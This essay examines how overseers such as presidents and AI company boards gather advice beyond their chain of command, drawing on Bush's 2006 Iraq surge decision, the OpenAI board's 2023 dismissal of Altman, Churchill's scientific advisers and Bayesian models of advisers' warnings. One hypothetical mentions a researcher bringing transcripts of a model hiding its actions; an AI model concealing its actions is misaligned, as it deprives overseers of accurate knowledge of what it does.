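Bush doubted Casey's strategy more than he showed. *Bargaining with the Military* (Payne, 2023) draws on dozens of interviews with officials and generals, and on a 2015 interview in which Bush said he had concluded by June 12, 2006, that the strategy could not work. Over the summer Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, had his staff send Casey about fifty hard questions, hoping Casey would rethink the strategy himself. On August 17 Bush told his commanders that if the Iraqis couldn't do the job, "we will," but Casey kept recommending his own plan.

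In October a member of Hadley's staff wrote a paper outlining a possible increase in troops, or "surge". It recommended five more brigades of several thousand soldiers each. Hadley gave the paper to General Peter Pace, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had already asked a group of colonels to review the war. After the Republicans lost the congressional elections on November 7, Bush replaced his secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, and ordered a formal review by all the departments involved.

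The American Enterprise Institute held its own planning exercise over the weekend of December 9 and 10. Kagan's group worked out how many troops it would take to secure Baghdad, with help from active and retired officers. One of them was Jack Keane, a retired general and former second-ranking officer in the Army. In September he had pressed Rumsfeld and Pace to change the strategy. In Frontline's *Gen. Jack Keane (Ret.)*, he recalls that the White House called him on the Friday before the exercise and asked him to see the president on Monday.

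Bush met with five experts in the Oval Office on December 11. Keane said that only protecting the population could still work, and that this would take more troops. Two other retired generals, Wayne Downing and Barry McCaffrey, opposed a surge. McCaffrey said he told Bush it was a "fool's errand" because more troops would not change the underlying conflict, according to HeraldNet's *Bush holds to Iraq plan*. Stephen Biddle, a defense analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, criticized the gradual withdrawal that a bipartisan commission had just recommended. Cohen advised Bush to talk to younger officers as well as generals.

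Keane and Kagan briefed Vice President Dick Cheney in detail that afternoon. Two days later, on December 13, Bush went to the Pentagon to meet the Joint Chiefs, who preferred to keep the existing strategy.

Casey eventually agreed to a smaller increase. Robert Gates, the new secretary of defense, visited Baghdad before Christmas and returned with Casey's request for two brigades. Casey also wanted a third in reserve in Kuwait and two more on call in the United States, HeraldNet reported. Bush sent all five to Iraq. He announced the surge on January 10, 2007, and gave Casey's command to General David Petraeus.

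### What the commanders did not know

Michael Mullen, then head of the Navy, told Payne that even Pace was unsure what was going on in the White House. The chiefs grew more alarmed when they heard that Keane had been briefing the president. Peter Schoomaker, the head of the Army, wanted to know what Keane was doing there "when we can't see the President."

The Bush administration later denied that it had shut the military out. The White House's *Mr. Woodward's Reporting vs. Mr. Woodward's Editorializing* (2008) defends the administration by quoting *The War Within*, a critical book by the journalist Bob Woodward. On November 26, for instance, Pace told Bush in person that the military opposed a surge. The next day he told the other chiefs, "I walked out happy because I got my views on the table." The White House chose passages that suited it, but they show that Pace conveyed the chiefs' views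 to Bush. However, the chiefs' own meeting with Bush came two days after Keane's.

The people in charge of the war knew less about what their fellow officers were telling the White House. Meghan O'Sullivan, who handled Iraq on the National Security Council staff, had spent months talking with Petraeus, who was in Kansas revising the Army's manual on fighting insurgencies and had no formal role in Iraq. Raymond Odierno, who became Casey's second-in-command late in the year, discussed a new approach with Keane and Petraeus and reached the White House through indirect contacts. Odierno told Payne that he had to be very careful because he was working for Casey.

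Odierno also seems to have gone through his chain of command. Emptywheel's *The Surge's Virgin Birth* quotes the journalist Thomas Ricks, who wrote that Keane advised Odierno to ask for five brigades and that Casey dismissed the idea when Odierno raised it. If the White House had listened only to Casey, it might never have learned that his deputy disagreed with him.

Abizaid took "great umbrage" when he learned of these contacts and called them "very unprofessional." He and Casey were disappointed that neither Keane nor Petraeus had phoned them. Petraeus says in his defense that the war was going badly and that by then his thoughts would have been no use to either man. He may be right, but a phone call would have taken little effort, and the two generals could at least have prepared an answer.

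Casey also told Payne that the figure of five brigades surprised him, though he had some warning. Pace mentioned five brigades to his colonels on November 20, according to extracts from Woodward's articles in Small Wars Journal's *The War Within* (2008). Two days later, Casey discussed a possible surge with the chiefs and the same colonels. Perhaps nobody told him the number, or he didn't think Bush was seriously considering it.

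Bush probably weakened Casey more by not stating his doubts plainly than by consulting others. He had stopped believing in Casey's strategy by June, but went on praising him in public and never told him to produce another. Casey has since blamed himself for offering Bush only one option instead of several. He might have offered more if Bush had been plain with him. A safety committee that has lost confidence in a chief executive's plan should probably tell him so, because he may treat even fifty pointed questions as a request for more detail.

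Casey's experience also fits Friebel and Raith's model, in which managers fear that a subordinate who talks directly to the top boss will replace them. Petraeus privately advised the White House that Iraq needed more troops than Casey wanted, and then got Casey's job. A chief executive who knew this history would have some reason to be nervous when a director asked to meet the head of research alone.

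### Keane's private channel in 2007

After the surge began, Keane became an adviser to Petraeus and visited Iraq periodically. He also reported to Cheney, and by mid-September 2007 he had briefed him privately five times that year. Bush attended a few of Keane's meetings with the vice president. Keane complained to Cheney that Petraeus had "an unsupportive chain of command" and that the Joint Chiefs worried more about breaking the Army and the Marines than about winning.

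Bush also used the channel to send messages to Petraeus. In September 2007, when Petraeus testified to Congress, many in the administration were pressing him to reduce his forces quickly. Bush asked Keane to tell Petraeus that he could have "as much force as he needs for as long as he needs it." According to The Washington Times (2008), which summarizes Woodward's book, Bush told neither Gates nor Hadley about this. Petraeus said he wished the president would tell his superiors at Central Command and the Pentagon. They were the ones pressing him, and a private message to him could not change their minds.

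By then Casey had left Iraq to become head of the Army. In the summer of 2007 he ran into Keane at a military hospital and told him that he was promoting a policy other people had to answer for. "We're accountable," Casey said. "You're not accountable, Jack." Keane had urged Rumsfeld to replace Casey the year before, so Casey may have had a personal grievance, but his point was fair. If the surge had failed, Congress would have questioned Petraeus, Gates and the chiefs, while Keane could have gone back to private life.

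Mullen went further when he succeeded Pace as chairman. He told colleagues that he wanted to "get Keane back in the box", according to an extract from Woodward quoted by CDR Salamander (2008), a blog on military affairs. He then told Keane, "I don't want you going to Iraq anymore and helping Petraeus." Emptywheel's *Is Cheney Behind the Attack on Obama's Plans to Withdraw from Iraq?* adds that Mullen tried to end Keane's clearance to travel there, but Cheney's office restored it.

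Keane's private channel in 2007 was more clearly harmful than anything in 2006. In 2006 he advised Bush in the Oval Office alongside people who disagreed with him, in front of eight or nine note-takers, and then Bush decided. In 2007 he carried private messages between Bush and Petraeus, a field commander, so Gates could not know what Bush had promised Petraeus. The channel strengthened Petraeus, who knew that the president was behind him, but it weakened everyone between them in the chain of command.

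A director could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose she asks a trusted outside expert to tell the head of testing that the board will support delaying a model's release. The head of testing may then stop looking for a compromise with the chief executive, without the chief executive knowing why. If the director wants the delay, she should raise it with the chief executive and the rest of the board.

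### What Bush did to keep the generals' support

Bush and Hadley tried not to simply impose the surge. When Hadley gave Pace the paper on five brigades in October, he asked only that Pace consider it in his own review. Hadley wanted the idea to come from the military if possible, because he feared the generals would resist a plan they had not thought of themselves. The formal review in November included representatives of the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs, who argued against a surge during much of the review.

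Bush made his greatest effort on December 13, when he went to meet the chiefs in the Tank, a Pentagon conference room that Rumsfeld had refused to enter for years. He listened for nearly two hours. Schoomaker said that repeated tours in Iraq and Afghanistan were wearing out the troops. Bush replied that defeat would strain the force more, but he promised to enlarge the Army and the Marine Corps. When the chiefs complained that the State Department and other civilian agencies were doing too little, he promised to send more civilians. They also doubted that Iraqi forces would turn up or treat Sunnis fairly, so Bush said he would first get a public commitment from Iraq's prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki. Maliki made that commitment four days before Bush announced the surge.

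The chiefs left unenthusiastic, but they agreed to draft a plan for a surge, which the Pentagon had been slow to do when Bush's aides asked. Pace later told Hadley that the new strategy had addressed the chiefs' reservations and that he was comfortable with it. Bush had put off his speech on the new strategy before he met the chiefs, partly to give Gates time to visit Iraq.

It is less clear how much the chiefs could still have changed. Bush had favored a surge since October, according to the Washington Examiner, though on the afternoon of the Pentagon meeting he told reporters he had heard "opinions that matter a lot to me" (Bush 2006, *Remarks Following a Meeting With Senior Department of Defense Officials*). Payne calls the meeting "a kabuki dance", a performance the White House arranged to secure a compromise and an appearance of unity. Bush later described his effort as "practical",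 since open dissent among the chiefs could have encouraged Republicans in Congress to fight him over money for the war.

That judgment seems a little harsh. The chiefs got a larger Army, which mattered to them, and Bush heard their best arguments before he gave the order. But they had little chance of changing his mind, and people notice when a leader asks for their views after deciding. A safety committee that wants to keep a chief executive's trust should ask him to answer an outside expert's criticism before the committee makes up its mind.

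### Whether the outsiders changed Bush's mind

Ricks describes Keane as the "spiritual godfather" of the surge. Former White House officials disagree, and Hadley has called Keane an "external validator", someone whose reputation made an existing option easier for others to accept. The main proposals for extra troops support Hadley on the size of the surge, because his staff had settled on five brigades two months before Keane saw Bush.

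| When | Who | Extra brigades proposed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Keane, to Rumsfeld | Five to eight |
| October 2006 | Hadley's staff | Five |
| December 2006 | Casey | Two in Baghdad, with three in reserve |
| Before the announcement in January 2007 | Petraeus, to the White House | At least five |
| January 2007 | Bush's order | Five |

But Keane's proposal to Rumsfeld came before the October paper. The Washington Examiner reports that the staff who wrote the paper had advice from a loose group of serving officers, retired officers and civilian experts. Some of Keane's thinking could have reached Bush through them long before December.

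Outsiders also supplied practical knowledge that the White House lacked. Biddle told Payne that the National Security Council did not have Keane's military expertise. Keane explained to Bush how soldiers would clear a neighborhood and then live in it, and why they did not have to secure all six million people in Baghdad at once. They could begin with the mixed Sunni and Shia districts in the center, where about 1.8 million people lived. Keane also wanted to send troops to Anbar province at the same time, so that insurgents there could not undermine the operation in the capital. Bush sent troops to both places, although his own staff had also been urging him to act in Anbar.

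The White House learned only through back channels that enough troops were available for a surge, according to *Roundtable XXII-7* (Lebovic, Hazelton and colleagues, 2020), a scholarly discussion of interviews with the participants. The military had strongly resisted sending more troops. If Bush had not known they were available, he could have believed that he had no choice.

McCaffrey and Downing, by contrast, do not appear to have changed anything. Both were among the five experts, and they shared the doubts of Casey, Abizaid and the chiefs. Cheney had long favored more troops, and on the evening of December 11 one of his advisers phoned Keane to say that Keane's meeting with Bush had been "decisive." It may have felt that way to people who already agreed with Keane. If Bush was mainly listening for support, it matters less whether the five were a fair sample of expert opinion.

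Most likely, Bush had already decided that he wanted something like a surge before outsiders helped him work out how to carry it out and gave him the confidence to order it. But this conclusion depends heavily on memory. Bush and his aides gave many of these accounts after violence had fallen, when they had reason to remember favoring the surge early. Keane's supporters had as much reason to remember that he persuaded the White House.

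### Feaver and his critics

Feaver (2011), in *The Right to Be Right*, used the surge to judge the dispute between Huntington's followers and Cohen's, and argued that it vindicated neither side. If Bush had deferred to his commanders, as Huntington's followers would advise, there would have been no surge. If he had strictly followed Cohen's side and simply overruled them, he might have provoked a "revolt of the generals", with officers resigning or criticizing the plan before Congress. The surge could then have lost the political support it needed. Feaver concluded that Bush's mixture of persuasion and command worked better than either approach would have.

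Feaver had worked on the National Security Council staff during the review, so he knew the process unusually well but also had a reason to judge it favorably. He relied partly on interviews with people he did not name, whose accounts other scholars cannot easily check. Ricks attacked the article, and the two men argued in public about who deserved credit for the surge.

The political scientists Richard Betts and Michael Desch each responded to Feaver in the same journal, in *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision* (Betts, Desch and Feaver 2011). Desch had argued in 2007 that the administration's civilians had meddled too much in military matters and should return to something like Huntington's division of labor. Someone who shares that view can accept that the surge helped and still distrust how Bush reached it, because a president who habitually seeks out more agreeable generals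 will sometimes find ones who are wrong. In 2003 the same administration had brushed aside General Eric Shinseki's public doubts about its plans for occupying Iraq, and he turned out to be right.

Betts has also questioned the reasoning behind the surge. Bush took encouragement from the long American military presence in countries such as Germany and Japan, which became stable democracies. In an essay that Hazelton praises, Betts points out that the Allies had completely defeated those countries before occupying them, whereas Iraq was in a civil war. Hazelton adds that American officials gave little thought to what Iraqi leaders wanted. In his consultations, Bush seems to have heard much more about how American troops should fight than about whether Maliki's government wanted to share power with Sunnis.

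Mackubin Owens, in *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, blames the generals instead, arguing that they insisted on having their advice followed and then worked to undermine Bush's decision. If he is right, Bush had good reason to look elsewhere for advice, and his efforts to win the generals over were less successful than Feaver thinks. But some of what Owens calls undermining could have been ordinary disagreement. Schoomaker's worry about exhausted troops, for example, was part of his job.

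Feaver's conclusion also rests on a single decision. Duck of Minerva's *Social Science and Bush Policy Towards Iraq* (2011), a post on a political science blog, criticizes him for explaining the surge without developing a general account of how presidents decide to deploy troops. Payne partly addresses this by comparing Bush with Barack Obama, who also bypassed his senior military adviser, Mullen. In 2011 Obama's White House took advice on leaving troops in Iraq from Mullen's deputy, James Cartwright, without Mullen's knowledge. Mullen still resented it years later. Payne concludes that bypassing advisers can make them trust a president less, and so may increase the risk of the open dispute he was trying to avoid.

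### Why violence fell in 2007

The sharp fall in violence in Iraq after the surge does not by itself show that Bush was right to go around his commanders, because it may have had other causes. Woodward argues that three other developments mattered at least as much as the surge. American forces had new secret methods for finding and killing insurgent leaders. Sunni tribal leaders in Anbar had turned against al-Qaeda in the autumn of 2006, before the surge, in a movement that became known as the Awakening. And in August 2007 the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr suspended his militia's operations. Hadley replied that the surge had "enabled" all three. The surge cannot have started the Awakening, though it may have helped the movement survive and spread.

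Biddle, who had advised Bush on December 11, later argued with two colleagues that the surge and the Awakening had worked together. *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, by Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues, challenged that explanation. Violence may also have fallen partly because militias had already driven their victims out of mixed neighborhoods. Keane saw some of this in the spring of 2007, when he visited Sunni districts of Baghdad that had become ghost towns. He also reported that sectarian murders had dropped from as many as 1,200 around January to 400 or 500 by the start of May. The last of the surge troops were not due until June, so either the first brigades were very effective or something else was also reducing the killing.

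The longer-term results were worse. Maliki's government remained sectarian and corrupt, and Lebovic writes that these conditions helped the Islamic State prosper. A good process might have led Bush to ask earlier what would happen once the violence fell.

Even an undisputed success would be only weak evidence that Bush made the decision well. Suppose a good process finds a workable plan 60% of the time and a poor one 40%, and an observer starts out thinking Bush's process was equally likely to be good or poor. One success should raise the observer's estimate that the process was good from 50% to 60%. If violence would have fallen half the time even under an unworkable plan, the same success should raise the estimate only to about 53%.

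## Are the people an overseer hears from a fair sample?

Bush heard retired generals argue both for and against the surge. But an overseer who waits for people to come to her may hear only one side, because people with a grievance or a cause are more likely to get in touch than people who think all is well. The same may happen if she calls only people she already trusts.

### What a volunteer's warning is worth

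Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that an unreleased model has a serious problem. Ten researchers have tested the model. Each has a 70% chance of being worried if the problem exists and a 30% chance if it doesn't, since careful people sometimes worry about nothing. One of the ten phones the director to say she is worried.

If any worried researcher would have phoned, the director has learned almost nothing from the call. Among ten researchers, at least one would be worried 97% of the time even if the model were fine. The call should raise the director's estimate of the chance of a serious problem from 10% to only about 10.3%. The director would learn more by asking researchers chosen at random.

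| What the director learns | How likely this is if the problem exists | How likely this is if it doesn't | Chance of a problem afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten is worried and phones | Over 99.9% | 97.2% | 10.3% |
| One researcher chosen at random is worried | 70% | 30% | 20.6% |
| Four of five chosen at random are worried | 36.0% | 2.8% | 58.5% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For one researcher chosen at random, the director multiplies 10% by 70% to get 7%, and 90% by 30% to get 27%. The chance of a problem is then 7 out of 34, or 20.6%.

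A director should take a volunteer's warning more seriously at a company where people are afraid to speak up. If each worried researcher has only a 10% chance of calling, a call raises the chance of a problem to about 18%, nearly as much as hearing the same worry in a random interview would.

The figures also assume that the researchers are independent, meaning that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Colleagues who eat lunch together and read the same reports are not independent. If all five had adopted the view of one respected colleague, hearing that all five were worried would raise the chance to only 20.6%.

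Evidence that others can check matters more than the number of researchers who are worried. If the volunteer brings transcripts of the model hiding its actions, and another team reproduces the behavior, it no longer matters whether one researcher was worried or nine. If the transcripts turn out to come from a broken test, the concerns of four researchers who relied on that test give the director little reason to worry.

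But people select evidence too. If 1 transcript in 100 looks sinister by accident, a researcher who reads 200 has an 87% chance of finding at least one that does. The director should ask how many transcripts she read before she found it.

### What OpenAI's directors did not know

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

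Toner has since said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024), and she repeated this under oath in 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She also said Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund. She added that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked (quoted in ITPro, *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*).

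Some of these complaints are stronger than others. People at OpenAI reportedly thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and outsiders had been using the underlying model for months, so executives may not have thought the release was worth reporting to the board. OpenAI says Altman had no financial interest in the fund. The complaint about safety processes is the most serious, because checking those processes was part of the directors' job and they had few other ways to learn about them.

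### Sutskever's memo and its main source

For at least a year, Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman. He testified that he was waiting until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which became true after several left the board. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he then confided some of his concerns to Toner, who called this a starting point for the decision. He had not often been in contact with her or McCauley before then.

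The independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, including screenshots. He wrote a 52-page document, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the document to the three independent directors in a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

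Most or perhaps all of the screenshots, and many of the stories, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati after she talked with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, one of Y Combinator's founders, has since said that it did not fire Altman but asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

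OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about this in a deposition in October 2025. When she asked why he had not spoken to the people he named in the document, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested that the directors talk to certain employees but did not know whether they had. He said he had fully believed Murati and had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." He still thought secondhand knowledge could be useful as a reason to investigate further.

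In one of the document's more important claims, Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought of the internal safety board's review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever did not ask Kwon about this. By the time of the deposition, he realized he had never known firsthand whether Altman supported or opposed the review, and he did not know whether it had taken place.

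Murati later gave her own account under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her, falsely in her view, that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she also described him telling different people opposite things. The oath makes her claims more credible, but her testimony does not add a second witness, because she had been Sutskever's source.

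The directors had also dealt with Altman themselves, and all four concluded that they could not believe what he told them. Fortune (2024), citing the New York Times, reported that they drew partly on Murati's criticism of him. But as far as the public record shows, they learned about his conduct inside the company mainly from two of his most senior colleagues. A few conversations with working-level researchers would have helped them judge whether those two colleagues' views were typical.

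### The five days after the dismissal

The directors made Murati interim chief executive, but she quickly began trying to bring Altman back, and they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch. Her attempt to bring Altman back is evidence against a suspicion that Friebel and Raith's model might raise, that she gave evidence against him to get his job.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, and later said he wanted to keep the company from collapsing. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

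Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had badly misjudged several hundred people they seem to have hardly known. But the letter was not a fair sample of opinion either. Employees signed under their own names while their colleagues watched, and many had shares that would lose value if the company collapsed. Some who distrusted Altman may have signed because they feared losing their jobs.

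Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she had not acted, but Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Both agree that Altman's dismissal could hardly have succeeded without Murati. The directors had relied on her criticism of Altman without finding out whether she would support removing him.

### The directors' defence and the outside review

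Toner's main defence is that the directors could not have investigated openly. She said that if Altman had suspected anything, he would have done everything in his power to undermine them before they could act. Asking Lightcap or Kwon to confirm a story might well have alerted him. She also told the court that no single incident had caused the dismissal. The directors had seen a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight, so they might have reached the same decision even if some of the stories were wrong.

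A former director who had voted to dismiss Altman, possibly Toner, told jurors of a "toxic culture of lying", according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors.

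In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the previous board's removal of Sam Altman. OpenAI reported that the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had described their reasons accurately in public. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

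WilmerHale concluded that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. This is consistent with Toner's account, since a director who believes she has received false information about safety processes may lose trust in the chief executive without knowing of any dangerous product. According to OODAloop (2024), Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said the review had found that the old board acted in good faith.

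OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot see which of Sutskever's claims the lawyers confirmed. The committee that chose the lawyers belonged to a board that had already brought Altman back. That is a reason to want the full report, though it doesn't show that the review was biased.

In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded from their experience that companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments should regulate AI. They may be right about profit, but the directors could also have done more with the powers they had. Before acting, they could have hired their own law firm to compare Altman's statements with the safety board's records, then interview Lightcap, Kwon and the others on a single day, leaving Altman little time to interfere.

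Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. The directors were right to listen to him, given what he was alleging, but they should have investigated the claims in his document before treating them as findings.

### Jones, Lindemann and Churchill

Churchill's wartime dealings with scientists show that a trusted adviser can bring a leader both excellent information and bad estimates. In June 1940 Reginald Victor Jones, a 28-year-old physicist in British air intelligence, suspected that German bombers were following narrow radio beams to their targets at night. On June 21 Churchill called him to a meeting of ministers, air marshals and senior scientists. Jones first took the summons for a practical joke, he recalled in his memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978).

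Several of those present doubted Jones, including Henry Tizard, the government's leading adviser on air defence. Some experts thought that radio waves of that kind would not bend far enough around the earth to reach England. Jones spoke for about twenty minutes. He had a decoded German message, notes from a crashed bomber, and a captured landing receiver that was much more sensitive than landing required.

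That night an RAF aircraft searched for the beams and found them, and British engineers soon began to jam them. If Churchill had just counted the senior experts for and against, he might have ignored Jones, but he could have the claim checked within hours.

Churchill found Jones through his friend and scientific adviser, the physicist Frederick Lindemann, who had taught Jones at Oxford. Jones had taken his evidence to Lindemann first, and Lindemann doubted the physics until Jones persuaded him. An equally able young scientist whom Lindemann did not know, or did not like, might never have reached Churchill.

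In March 1942 Lindemann told Churchill that by bombing German cities, Britain could destroy the homes of about a third of Germany's population by the middle of 1943, and that this would probably break the population's morale. He based the estimate on surveys of damage in Hull and Birmingham, which he used to calculate how many people a ton of bombs would make homeless.

Tizard thought the estimate of the damage five times too high. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who advised the Navy, checked it separately and thought it six times too high. The critics doubted, among other things, that enough bombers would be available and that their crews could find the targets. Lindemann replied to Tizard that he had made the estimate partly to spare the prime minister some arithmetic. The novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow, who told the story in *Science and Government* (1961), wrote that a survey after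 the war found the estimate ten times too high.

The Air Ministry had already ordered attacks on the centers of German cities six weeks before the estimate, but the estimate gave Churchill a scientific reason to continue. Lindemann was not always optimistic about bombing. In 1941 he had arranged for a civil servant, David Butt, to compare crews' reports with photographs. Butt found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them.

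Snow was Tizard's friend, and his version is unkind to Lindemann. Tizard and Blackett had reasons for bias too, because they had quarreled bitterly with Lindemann over air defence in the 1930s. But they had set out their arithmetic, so Churchill could have asked someone neutral to check both sets of figures. He could hardly have judged the dispute by the men's reputations, because he already trusted Lindemann far more than the other two.

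### The Pentagon's reading of the intelligence on Iraq

In 2002, officials working for Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, believed that the CIA was underrating the links between Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq and al-Qaeda. They reread the intelligence reports and prepared their own briefing, which they gave to Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, and George Tenet, the director of the CIA. In September they gave it to senior White House staff, including Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser.

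In 2007, the Pentagon's inspector general found that Feith's office had sent senior leaders "alternative intelligence assessments" without clearly showing where they differed from the consensus of the intelligence agencies. He also found that the available intelligence did not support the staff's description of the relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda as "mature" and "symbiotic". He concluded that the office's work was legal and authorized but "inappropriate".

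The staff also changed the briefing for different audiences. At the White House, they showed a slide criticizing how the intelligence agencies assessed such evidence. They had left that slide out when they briefed Tenet, so he could not answer the criticism of his analysts before the White House heard it.

Feith defended his office by arguing that his staff had criticized intelligence rather than produced it, that their superiors had asked for the work, and that policymakers ought to question the CIA. He had a point, because the agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. A few more officials challenging that consensus might have done some good.

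But Feith's office challenged it in the direction its leaders already favored, and the White House heard the challenge but not the reply. An AI developer's director could be in the same position if an outside expert privately told her that the company's tests were worthless. She should show the criticism to the people who ran the tests, without naming the expert if he prefers, and read their answer before drawing a conclusion.

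### George's multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy for one-sided advice. He wanted presidents to hear people argue, in front of one another, for competing policies they believed in. The president would listen like a magistrate and then decide.

George thought this would work only if the advocates were roughly equal in expertise, information, staff, influence and bargaining skill. The president also had to take part and allow enough time for a real argument. Otherwise the department with the most resources would win, whatever the merits of its case. At an AI developer, a researcher with a six-page report would face a chief executive with a legal team, a finance department and years of practice at talking to directors.

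To keep the contest fair, George gave one official the job of managing it. This "custodian" would strengthen the weaker side, find an advocate for any serious option that lacked one, and arrange independent checks on important claims. George warned that a custodian who also argued for a policy would lose the others' trust. For a safety committee, the custodian could be a staff member who makes sure the researcher sees the executives' paper beforehand and gets equal time.

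In George's view, a person who merely plays devil's advocate is less useful because everyone knows he is playing a part. President Lyndon Johnson's aides sometimes called George Ball the house devil's advocate, though he sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam. They could then feel they had heard the other side without having to take it seriously.

The political scientist I. M. Destler replied to George that multiple advocacy takes a lot of a president's time and may not suit every president. The time it takes is a bigger problem for part-time directors. They could use multiple advocacy only for decisions they cannot easily reverse, such as releasing a model's weights, and rely on shorter conversations for the rest.

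### When a biased adviser is useful

A single biased adviser can sometimes be more useful than a neutral one, even without the opposing advisers George wanted for balance. Randall Calvert proved a version of this in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) for a leader who already leans towards one option and gets only a simple recommendation. An adviser who shares her leaning will usually confirm it, so when he recommends the other option, the evidence must be strong and she has good reason to change her mind.

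Suppose a director leans towards releasing a model and would delay it only if she thought the chance of a serious problem was above 30%. As before, her initial estimate is 10%. Three advisers interpret the same kind of evidence equally well and differ only in how much evidence it takes to alarm them.

| Adviser | Recommends delay if the problem exists | Recommends delay if it doesn't | Chance of a problem after "delay" |
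|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favors release | 16% | 2% | 47% |
| Neutral | 70% | 30% | 20.6% |
| Strongly favors caution | 98% | 84% | 11.5% |

Only the adviser who favors release can change the director's decision. The neutral adviser warns her more often, but she would release the model despite those warnings. Similarly, a director who leans towards delay should pay close attention if a researcher known for worrying tells her a model is safe enough.

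However, the adviser who favors release stays silent about 84% of serious problems, so his silence should not reassure the director much. She must also know which way he leans. Calvert's result depends on advisers giving only a recommendation. If the neutral adviser can show her the transcripts and explain them, she doesn't have to infer the strength of the evidence from who is worried by it.

### Experts' funding and their ties to developers

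An overseer therefore needs to know what her outside experts stand to gain. Experts with no ties to a developer are hard to find, because most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Many outside experts once worked for a developer, own its stock, hope for a job there, or depend on it for access to models. Contract terms can protect what an assessor publishes, but he may still want the developer to invite him back.

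Research on tobacco gives some idea of how much such ties can matter. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 39 that concluded it was not harmful, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. The industry may have paid some of these authors to change their minds, but it could also have looked for scientists who already agreed with it. Similarly, if a director lets executives choose the outside expert, they may choose one who already agrees with them, even if that expert is honest.

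Critics of the developers have ties as well. A few wealthy donors pay for much of the independent work on AI safety, so researchers at separate institutes may depend on the same foundation. One of the largest donors, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. One of its founders, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Experts with the same donor can still disagree, but a director should not count each of their opinions as independent.

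People also tend to enter AI safety research because they already think AI is dangerous. They may be right, and they often know the subject better than anyone else, but a director who consulted only them would hear more alarm than she would from AI experts in general. If she consulted only engineers who build products, she would probably hear less alarm.

Ties can damage an overseer's credibility too. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and that organization's personal links to Anthropic's leaders. The directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic the weekend after Altman's dismissal, and Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive. None of this shows that she acted for Anthropic's benefit, but it made her motives easy for Altman's supporters to question.

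Directors' interests may also affect whom they choose to hear. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors sit on the company's board as well, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." A director in that position may overrate the judgment of an optimistic expert.

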